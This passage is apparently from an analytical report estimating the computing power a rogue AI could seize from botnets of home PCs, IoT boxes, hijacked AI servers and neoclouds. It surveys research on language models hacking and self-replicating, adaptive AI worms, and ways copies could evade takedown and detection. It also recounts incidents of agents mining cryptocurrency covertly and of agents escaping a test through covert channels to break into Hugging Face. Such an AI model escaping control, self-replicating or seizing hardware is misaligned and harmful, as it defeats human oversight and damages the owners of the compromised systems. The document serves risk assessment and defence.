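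Epoch AI doubts that projects training AI over the internet will reach the frontier this decade. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. But this overstates how much training such a network could do, because Folding@home's computers didn't have to hold a large model or exchange updates. One of the biggest AI data centres is also more than 100 times as fast as Folding@home was, at the lower numerical precision that AI training allows.

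Even if the gap closed, we would learn little about home computers. A run can grow a hundredfold because twenty companies each contribute a larger cluster, with no households taking part. Nearly all the progress so far has come from data-centre chips or unusually powerful machines whose owners wanted to take part and met strict entry requirements. The most relevant evidence about a botnet of home computers is still BOINC's 4 per cent, which was for jobs that needed no cooperation between machines.

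The training runs are much better evidence about hijacked cloud servers. An AI that captured twenty clusters at different companies would have roughly the arrangement that Lidin and colleagues used, and could train across them over ordinary internet connections. It would have to replace any cluster that the owner took back, but the Covenant run coped with participants leaving as long as others were ready to take their place.

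## How much AI work a botnet of record size could do

A botnet of one million infected PCs could probably run somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand copies of a small but capable AI model at once. The estimate multiplies the headline by four shares:

copies = headline × share online × share that are gaming PCs × share of those with enough graphics memory × share of the time a model can run unnoticed

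Nobody knows any of these shares precisely, so each needs a low, a middle and a high value.

### Which computers could hold a model

The size of a model's weights sets the minimum memory:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 27 billion weights is a sensible size to test, because Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, found that an open-weight model of that size could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of itself there in a third of attempts. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up 13.5 gigabytes. It also needs memory for the text it is working on, and Windows needs some to draw the screen. A graphics card with 12 gigabytes is too small to hold all this, a 16-gigabyte card can just about hold it, and a 24-gigabyte card can hold it comfortably.

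The best public data on graphics cards come from a monthly survey of users of Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. In November 2026, 17.07 per cent of the surveyed computers had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and 2.32 per cent had 24, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). The total is 19.4 per cent, excluding a few larger cards.

These figures are unreliable. The share with 16 gigabytes fell by more than 9 percentage points in a month, while the shares with 8 and 12 gigabytes each rose by about 8. A change in who answered the survey is a more likely cause than a change in the cards people own, because so many people can't have switched cards in a month and the most popular model gained only 0.12 points. IT之家 instead credits the spread of a new generation of cards, and DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026) attributes the shift to declining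 interest in 16-gigabyte cards. HotHardware suspected a quirk of the survey in July, when 16 gigabytes briefly became the most common size. Valve, which runs Steam, has also admitted that its data listed the wrong amount of memory for some cards, as PC Gamer (2026) reports. The high value used here is 36 per cent, which TechRadar (2026) gives as the share with at least 16 gigabytes in July. The low value is 2.3 per cent, the share with 24 gigabytes.

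Steam's users are gamers, who buy much better graphics cards than other people. Steam has well over 100 million monthly users and Windows runs on more than a billion devices, so a middle guess is that one infected PC in ten resembles a Steam user's. The share could be as low as one in twenty, since infections last longest on old, neglected computers. It could be three in ten if the malware spread through pirated games, which would match Steinhardt's most generous assumption about accelerator chips.

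The share of the headline million that is online at a typical moment depends on what was counted. Torpig's record suggests 27 per cent if the figure counts distinct machines seen over ten days, but only 4 per cent if it counts internet addresses. The high value assumes that all million machines are still infected and, like volunteers' desktops, available 60 per cent of the time.

Finally, the model has to avoid interfering with the owner's use of the computer. It would fill most of the graphics card's memory, so a game would slow down or fail to start. On a computer that is idle for 16 hours a day, a cautious miner does about a third of the work it could do by running at full speed all day. The middle case uses that figure. The low case uses a tenth, and the high case uses two-thirds, which is equivalent to running at full speed in every idle hour.

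| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Online at once | 4%: 40,000 | 27%: 270,000 | 60%: 600,000 |
| Gaming PCs | 5%: 2,000 | 10%: 27,000 | 30%: 180,000 |
| With enough graphics memory | 2.3%: 46 | 19.4%: 5,200 | 36%: 65,000 |
| Copies running unnoticed | 10%: 5 | 33%: 1,700 | 67%: 43,000 |

The outer columns are extreme because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Changing one guess at a time and leaving the others at their middle values gives between 210 and 5,200 copies. The low end comes from requiring a 24-gigabyte card, and the high end from assuming that three in ten infected computers are gaming PCs.

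### What the copies could produce

A typical 16-gigabyte gaming card reads its memory at about 450 gigabytes per second, so it can read 13.5 gigabytes of weights 33 times a second and produce at most 33 tokens per second. Together, the 1,700 copies could produce up to about 58,000 tokens per second.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can go through the same weights 248 times a second. It also has enough memory to work on 30 texts at once, so it produces about 7,400 tokens per second. Eight H100s, the number in a standard server, would produce as much as the middle-case botnet. The gaming cards produce less because the weights leave them little memory for more than one text each.

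Even so, a botnet that is tiny by the AI industry's standards could do a lot of damage, because its 1,700 copies could each work on a separate job, and plenty of harmful jobs don't take much computing. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated the hardware needed for disinformation botnets, sexual extortion, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and found that consumer hardware could easily handle nearly all of them.

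### A trillion weights in 25 homes

Some of the strongest open-weight models are far larger, with about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Suppose an operator splits such a model across 25 home computers with 24-gigabyte graphics cards, putting 20 gigabytes of weights on each card and leaving 4 for the texts the model is processing.

If each hand-over between homes takes 50 milliseconds, the 25 hand-overs needed for each token take at least 1.25 seconds. A 500-token answer then takes more than ten minutes. An agent that has to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, one after another, needs about 35 hours.

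Batching, or working on many texts at once, recovers much of the total output. Upload speed is then probably the limit. A model of this size might pass on about 15 kilobytes per token, so a 20-megabit connection could carry roughly 170 tokens per second, spread over about 210 texts. Long documents would be slow to process, because passing on the data for a 10,000-token document would alone take a minute.

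Reliability is a bigger problem. If each computer is available 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 25 are available only 0.9^25 of the time, or about 7 per cent. With two computers holding each part of the model, at least one copy of every part is available 78 per cent of the time. With three, which requires 75 cards, this rises to 98 per cent. A system like Petals can switch to a spare computer partway through a text if the spare already has the right weights.

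But 90 per cent is generous for a hijacked gaming PC. In the middle case, the model can use a card for only a third of the time its computer is online. To have all 25 parts available at once nine times out of ten, the operator would need 14 cards per part, or 350 in all. The middle-case botnet has about 630 computers online with 24-gigabyte cards, enough for one such network. If the operator also used 16-gigabyte cards and split the model into 42 smaller parts, the botnet could support about eight networks, each taking at least 2.1 seconds per token.

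The operator also has to send the weights to the infected computers. Sending 500 gigabytes from one home at 20 megabits per second takes 2.3 days, compared with 90 minutes for the 13.5-gigabyte model. Only the first network would need this slow transfer. After that, each of its 25 computers could send its own 20 gigabytes to a new computer at the same time, which takes a little over two hours.

### Television boxes and AI servers

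Aisuru, Kimwolf and the two botnets seized with them had a combined total of three million IoT devices. Suppose two million are television boxes, half of them are online, and each has 1 gigabyte of memory to spare. Twenty boxes could hold the 27-billion-weight model split between them, and would take about 3.7 seconds per token, 2.7 to read the weights and one to pass results from box to box. If three boxes held each part of the model, the million online boxes would form about 16,700 chains and together produce 4,500 tokens per second, less than a single H100.

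If every box ran continuously, worked on several texts at once, and none were kept as spares, their total output could approach 370,000 tokens per second, equal to that of 50 H100s. But at that load, owners would notice their films stuttering.

Hijacked AI servers are much more useful than PCs. Suppose an intruder held 3,000 servers, slightly fewer than PoeLLM infected in total. Many servers that run AI software have no AI chip, because they only pass requests on to a model running elsewhere. If one in ten had a single 80-gigabyte chip, those 300 chips could produce 2.2 million tokens per second, nearly 40 times as much as the million PCs.

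If every server had eight such chips, the intruder would have 24,000, and each server could hold the entire trillion-weight model, with no hand-overs between buildings. Servers found by searching the internet for outdated software are very unlikely to all have eight, but the intruder's computing power depends heavily on which servers it gets. Both figures assume that the owners aren't using the chips themselves.

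### Compared with the world's AI chips

By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Gaming cards rate higher against an H100 by this measure than by token output. A 16-gigabyte card might do a tenth as much AI arithmetic per second as an H100, though a model that fills its memory can't use all that speed. In the ranges for PCs below, the low end is based on token output and the high end on arithmetic speed.

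| Hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Three million IoT devices | Less than 1 to 50 |
| One million PCs, middle case | 8 to 170 |
| One million PCs, high case | 190 to 4,300 |
| 3,000 AI servers, one in ten with a chip | 300 |
| 3,000 AI servers with eight chips each | 24,000 |
| Largest single data centre, June 2025 | 300,000 |
| World total, January 2026 | More than 15 million |

The data-centre figure comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace has held, the largest site now has more than 1.5 million. Smaller companies build on a similar scale. Poolside, a startup that *Import AI 432* describes as not well known, plans a first cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, each considerably faster than an H100.

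The world total is also out of date. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it ships as much computing power every 11 minutes as the middle-case botnet has on the generous measure.

Hijacking home computers would therefore bring a rogue AI almost no closer to matching a leading AI company. Badly guarded AI servers are a better source of computing power, but their supply is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Everyone else owned perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents, although thieves can also reach the five companies' chips through customers' accounts.

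### If small models keep improving

The estimate is weakest in its choice of model. It assumes a 27-billion-parameter model is the best a gaming PC can run, and what such a model can do changes every year.

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small models performed as well as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. An RTX 5090 also has 32 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as most of the cards counted in the middle case.

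Results on hacking tasks support the same conclusion, but with more caveats. In tests by Air and colleagues, one model with 35 billion weights failed to copy itself in all 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31. The 27-billion-weight model succeeded 33 per cent of the time, the same as GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and more than Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, which succeeded 6 per cent of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 81 per cent. The targets were easy, each with one known type of flaw and no defences. The 27-billion-weight model also ran on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a compressed copy on a gaming card might do worse.

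*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) reports that a small model running locally on ordinary hardware controlled a compromised machine without human help, but completed only 10.9 per cent of its tasks. It usually succeeded when the next step followed directly from what it had just seen, and failed when it had to recover from a mistake. The paper argues that one success in ten is still useful when attempts cost almost nothing and the malware can try thousands of machines. That is true of breaking in, but a copy that can't recover from errors would soon fail at running a botnet for months.

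Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. Large open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by six or seven months in cyber skills. Adding Osman's 18 months to the four gives a lag of almost two years for gaming cards, about twice Epoch AI's upper figure from 2025. On either estimate, a botnet could eventually run copies of something as capable as today's best models, but its opponents would have better ones by then.

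Better small models would make each copy more capable without adding many copies. A model half the size would fit on 12-gigabyte cards, and if it were good enough, the middle case would roughly double to 3,600 copies. If a good enough model fitted comfortably on 8-gigabyte cards, the total would be about 6,800. About three-quarters of the gaming PCs could then run it, so even smaller models could raise the total by only about another third.

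Models that don't need a graphics card would make a larger difference. Some recent designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The 35-billion-weight models that Air and colleagues tested use about 3 billion, which take up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. An ordinary computer can read that much from its main memory perhaps 20 or 30 times a second. All the weights still have to fit in memory, so the computer would need about 32 gigabytes. If one online PC in eight had that much, the middle case would rise to about 11,000 copies. Each copy would be less capable than the 27-billion-weight model, if the success rate of 13 per cent is a guide.

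Some new PCs come with a small model installed. Clark describes a prototype by the security company Dreadnode that used a small model on the victim's computer to find and exploit a badly configured program. Designing the prototype took a lot of human help, and most computers in use at the time had neither a model nor a chip fast enough to run one. As more PCs ship with both, malware could avoid sending gigabytes of weights, though it would have to work with whatever model it found.

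Legitimate users also benefit from better small models, and their computing power is growing at a rate that no botnet has sustained. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a botnet would have to multiply its computing power by 2.6 every year to keep its tiny share.

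## What would change if the operator were an AI

The people behind every botnet described so far wrote or bought the malware and decided what to do when defenders interfered. An AI could do both itself. It could vary its attacks from one machine to the next, and its copies could keep operating without orders. But it would need to transfer a large model between machines and find scarce hardware to run it on, which no criminal botnet has had to do.

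### Attacks that vary with the target

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws stops it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that works out an attack for each machine it encounters. It used an open-weight language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor in a data centre or a powerful workstation. When the worm captured a machine with such a processor, it installed another copy of the model there. Weaker machines, such as IoT devices, sent their queries to one of these copies.

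The researchers ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The 23.1 machines are 70 per cent of the network, but the researchers report 73.8 per cent, which seems to be the number of machines divided by the number of weaknesses. The worm also exploited three flaws published after the model's training had ended, by reading public advisories about them.

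The AI worm grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average, compared with 75 minutes for Mirai at the start and 23 minutes for Code Red. It probably grew faster in its first days, when most targets were still uninfected. In the growth equation, it has a higher cap than an ordinary worm because more machines are vulnerable to at least one of its attacks, but a lower K because reasoning about each machine takes time.

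The researchers had given every machine in the test a known type of weakness, which made it easier for the worm to spread. They had also given the worm no means of hiding or covering its tracks, which put it at a disadvantage. The results show that such a worm can spread through a badly maintained network, but they give little indication of how far it would get on one where security staff were looking for it.

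Outside reactions were mixed, and Page found that some experts saw no reason to panic. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, called the worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough. That is fair, since earlier studies had already shown AI agents breaking into computers, but this worm also kept itself running on the machines it took over, which was new.

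### Copying the whole model

Air and colleagues measured breaking in and copying separately. The estimates of botnet capacity are based on their 27-billion-parameter model. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 81% | 13% |
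| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |

For most of the models in the table, breaking in was easier than getting a copy to run. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unlike GPT-5.4, never produced a working copy. Some attempts failed because the transfer timed out or the model ran out of room for its working notes.

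The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In a single demonstration, they gave the 27-billion-weight model one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped the experiment. In a longer series of tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first step, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

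Even a 6 per cent success rate could be enough for an outbreak. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a copy made one attempt an hour for ten days and 6 per cent succeeded, it would produce about 14 more copies. If defenders removed each copy within 12 hours, it would produce only 0.7 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

This calculation assumes that every copy has an endless supply of suitable targets, which is unrealistic. The targets in the experiment were easy to break into and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also told the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that are reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

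In its October experiments, Anthropic used hardware that is much easier to find. Its researchers split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 cheap television boxes, where it produced less than half a token per second, according to ynet's *כמו וירוס*. Separately, a 9-billion-weight model set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation passed notes on its failures and successes to the next. But setting up a new device took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150.

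Only GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle, and it reached all eight test devices in four of five runs, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). The devices were software imitations of Android boxes with an unprotected maintenance port, so the model did not have to break in. GLM-5.2 is also far too large to run on such boxes. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not shown a model spreading between real household devices.

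Anthropic estimates that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of the AI, with the combined computing power of at most 40 H100s. That is two million boxes divided by 15, so Anthropic appears to assume that every box is on and available. Renting 40 H100s would cost about $1,900 a day at the price assumed earlier, less than a quarter of what Smominru earned a day from mining.

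### Copies that need no orders

Most takedowns cut infected machines off from their operator, which would achieve little against copies that each hold a complete model and their own instructions. In the chain from Canada to India, each copy passed on the original prompt and started its successor, so none had to wait for orders. Code Red and Slammer needed no orders either, but they couldn't change their behaviour when defenders responded.

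Guan and colleagues argue that their worm likewise has no single point whose removal would stop it. That is true as long as it holds several machines with graphics processors, but its copies on weaker machines depend on those few, much as Sality's ordinary bots depended on super peers. If defenders disconnected the machines with graphics processors, the other copies would be unable to plan. Traffic between the two groups might also help defenders find them, because a security camera does not normally exchange long texts with a workstation.

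Copies of an AI that worked together would need a way to recognise one another. Defenders who captured a machine running one copy could study how it recognised the others and then pose as a copy themselves, as they have done with peer-to-peer botnets. An AI could avoid this risk by isolating its copies, which would make them difficult to eliminate, but they would be less capable because they couldn't share stolen passwords, divide up work or warn each other.

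Police could not arrest the AI, but they could arrest people who helped it and freeze the accounts it used to rent servers. Defenders might also be able to test a copy of the AI, which they could never do with a criminal. If it ran on an open-weight model, they could download the same model and observe how it reacted to decoys or a lost connection. If the model was stolen, its developer could run the same tests on the original. The rogue AI might behave differently from the test copy after learning from experience, but the two would probably still share many weaknesses.

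### A command server rebuilt in six minutes

An AI might also rebuild a botnet faster than people can. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI unit, analyses 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's work with Gemini CLI, Google's AI programming tool. The criminal controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. In March 2026, after security software began blocking their connections, he told the AI to move the botnet to a new command server. The AI had the server running six minutes later, fixing several errors along the way.

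The botnet took longer to recover. When the criminal came back from a break an hour and a half later, no infected computers had connected. The AI eventually worked out that some traffic was still going to the old server and told him to shut it down. All the computers were back 2 hours and 40 minutes after his first instruction.

TrendAI concludes that takedowns will matter less if criminals can rebuild this quickly. The case supports this only weakly, because nobody had taken the botnet down. The criminal still had his old server, and the infected computers could still reach him. Kimwolf's operators, too, usually replaced blocked servers within hours. Emotet's operators needed ten months because they had lost their infected computers, which a new server would not have brought back.

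The AI also refused to write a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. It said that this crossed a line, although the criminal had persuaded it to ignore its restrictions on much of his other work. A rogue AI running a model without such restrictions would not face this obstacle. Air and colleagues note that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safety training by training the model further.

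### What agents have done outside replication tests

Real incidents provide evidence about what AI agents do when nobody has asked them to spread. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes one involving ROME, an agent that Alibaba trained to carry out long programming tasks. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and, without being told to, used some of Alibaba's hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers learned of this when Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic. Delafosse, in *Meta Ai Agent Triggers Severity 1 Incident*, compares the agent to a malicious insider.

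ROME is the closest known case to an AI taking computing power for itself, but it didn't have to capture any machines because it already had permission to run programs on the hardware it diverted to another use. A company that trains agents on thousands of chips may therefore face a simpler risk than a botnet, since an agent could misuse a small share of those chips without breaking into anything. There seems to be no public figure for how much computing power ROME diverted or for how long.

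The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with an OpenAI test of whether its agents could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had kept the agents off the internet. According to MixNews' *Агенты OpenAI без команды научились договариваться* (2026), the agents left messages for one another in a system that stored software packages. When OpenAI closed that channel, they used folder names instead. They then found a previously unknown flaw in the storage system and used it to reach the internet.

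On 9 July, one agent found a way to run its own code in an application on Modal, a cloud service. The next day, another found exposed Hugging Face login details and shared them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents combined these with several flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and gained full control of one. They also obtained passwords for databases, cloud services and the software that managed Hugging Face's servers.

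The incident shows that agents can escape a test on their own, divide up the work and break into a real company's servers within days. It is weaker evidence that they could keep control of those servers. They were looking for solutions to their test problems, and OpenAI found no sign of a wider goal. There is no report that they copied their models to Hugging Face's machines. The models were running on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop every agent by shutting down its own systems.

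The ability to switch off agents is of little use, however, while their developer doesn't know what they are doing. OpenAI did not detect unusual activity until 19 July, ten days after the agents had entered Modal and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Anthropic later searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

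### How defenders would respond

Defenders can use AI too. The data-security company Rubrik (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team used its own agents to help detect and stop the intrusion, and open models to reconstruct what had happened. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker reaches them. That could work well inside a company, which can give permission for its own machines. But hardly anyone will run a defensive agent for a neglected television box, and patching a stranger's box without permission would raise the same legal problems as deleting malware from it.

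An AI's copies would also leave more signs of their presence than ordinary malware does. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and new model-serving software among them. Moving the largest Qwen model meant sending about 119 gigabytes. A transfer that size would stand out on a home connection, but companies that work with AI routinely move files that large, and they have the hardware the AI would want most.

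*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control. It rates traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models as the most reliable sign to watch for. An agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning, so the company could notice it and cut it off. This would work against agents like the one Symantec captured if they used stolen keys to commercial models, but not against Guan and colleagues' worm, which ran its own model and contacted no AI company.

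A known rogue AI would probably draw a much stronger response than most botnets, whose cleanup has had low priority. If governments thought an AI was spreading, internet providers would face great pressure to quarantine customers, and cloud companies to check what their chips were running. The Conficker Working Group shows that worried rivals can cooperate quickly, but also that much of the cleanup can remain undone once the immediate danger has passed.

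Defenders would first have to recognise that an AI was the operator. A hijacked server running an AI model at night looks much like one mining cryptocurrency for a criminal, and its owner may delete the intruder's software without investigating further. The AI would have good reason to keep its operation small and ordinary-looking. If it did, it might draw no stronger a response than any other botnet.

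### How much computing power could it keep?

People who have studied the question disagree about how well authorities could keep hardware out of a rogue AI's hands. Some think it could keep a modest amount almost indefinitely. Gaming cards and data-centre chips are scattered around the world, and some companies rent them out with hardly any identity checks. An AI with money could pay people to buy chips in shops, set up fake startups or rent space in small data centres. If it operated as hundreds of separate groups, each with its own accounts and security, finding one would not necessarily lead investigators to the others. Air and colleagues similarly warn of a growing population of agents with no single off switch.

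Others expect the authorities to shut a rogue AI out of most of the supply of computing power. They accept that crimes that bring in money are hard to prevent, but think payments for computing power are easier to stop, because a few companies own most of the best chips. An AI that did more work would also leave more evidence. Over time, the untracked chips would be replaced by newer ones, which their makers and owners could control more carefully.

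The two positions differ less than they seem to. Those who think a rogue AI would be hard to eliminate generally don't claim that it could get 5 per cent of the world's chips or compete with a large company. If it ran 100 groups of eight H100s each, it would have 800 chips, or about 0.005 per cent of the world total in January 2026. Renting them would cost about $38,000 a day, more than four times Smominru's daily earnings from mining, so the AI would need to earn more than most botnets have.

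Whether such groups would last depends on how independent they were. If investigators had a 5 per cent chance of finding each group in any month, about 54 of the 100 would survive a year even if the AI never started a new one. But all the groups would run the same model and might make the same mistakes. A method that exposed one could then expose most of them at once, as happened with botnets whose machines all shared the same flaw. In past cases, small remnants have been hard to eliminate, but they were mostly on neglected machines, few of which contain an H100.

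Smaller chip-rental companies could change this. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips, had "limited cybersecurity". He wrote that the next agents to go rogue would try to take one over to run more copies of themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*. He urged the companies to improve their security and asked developers of models that are good at cybersecurity to help.

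Others in the industry share his concern. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) had criticised the same kind of company in August and covered problems such as container escapes, in which a customer's program breaks out of its container into the machine beneath. CoreWeave says it builds security into its whole service, and Nebius has brought in CrowdStrike to help protect its systems.

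A rogue AI would gain far more computing power from a neocloud than from a botnet. CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.58 billion, enough to rent about 590,000 chips around the clock at $2 per chip-hour. Capturing one chip in a thousand would give the AI about 590 chips, more than three times the highest middle-case estimate for a million hijacked PCs. However, paying customers use most of those chips and would complain if their work slowed down. CoreWeave also owns the machines, so once it found the intruder, it could disconnect and wipe them without asking a court or waiting for thousands of households to act.
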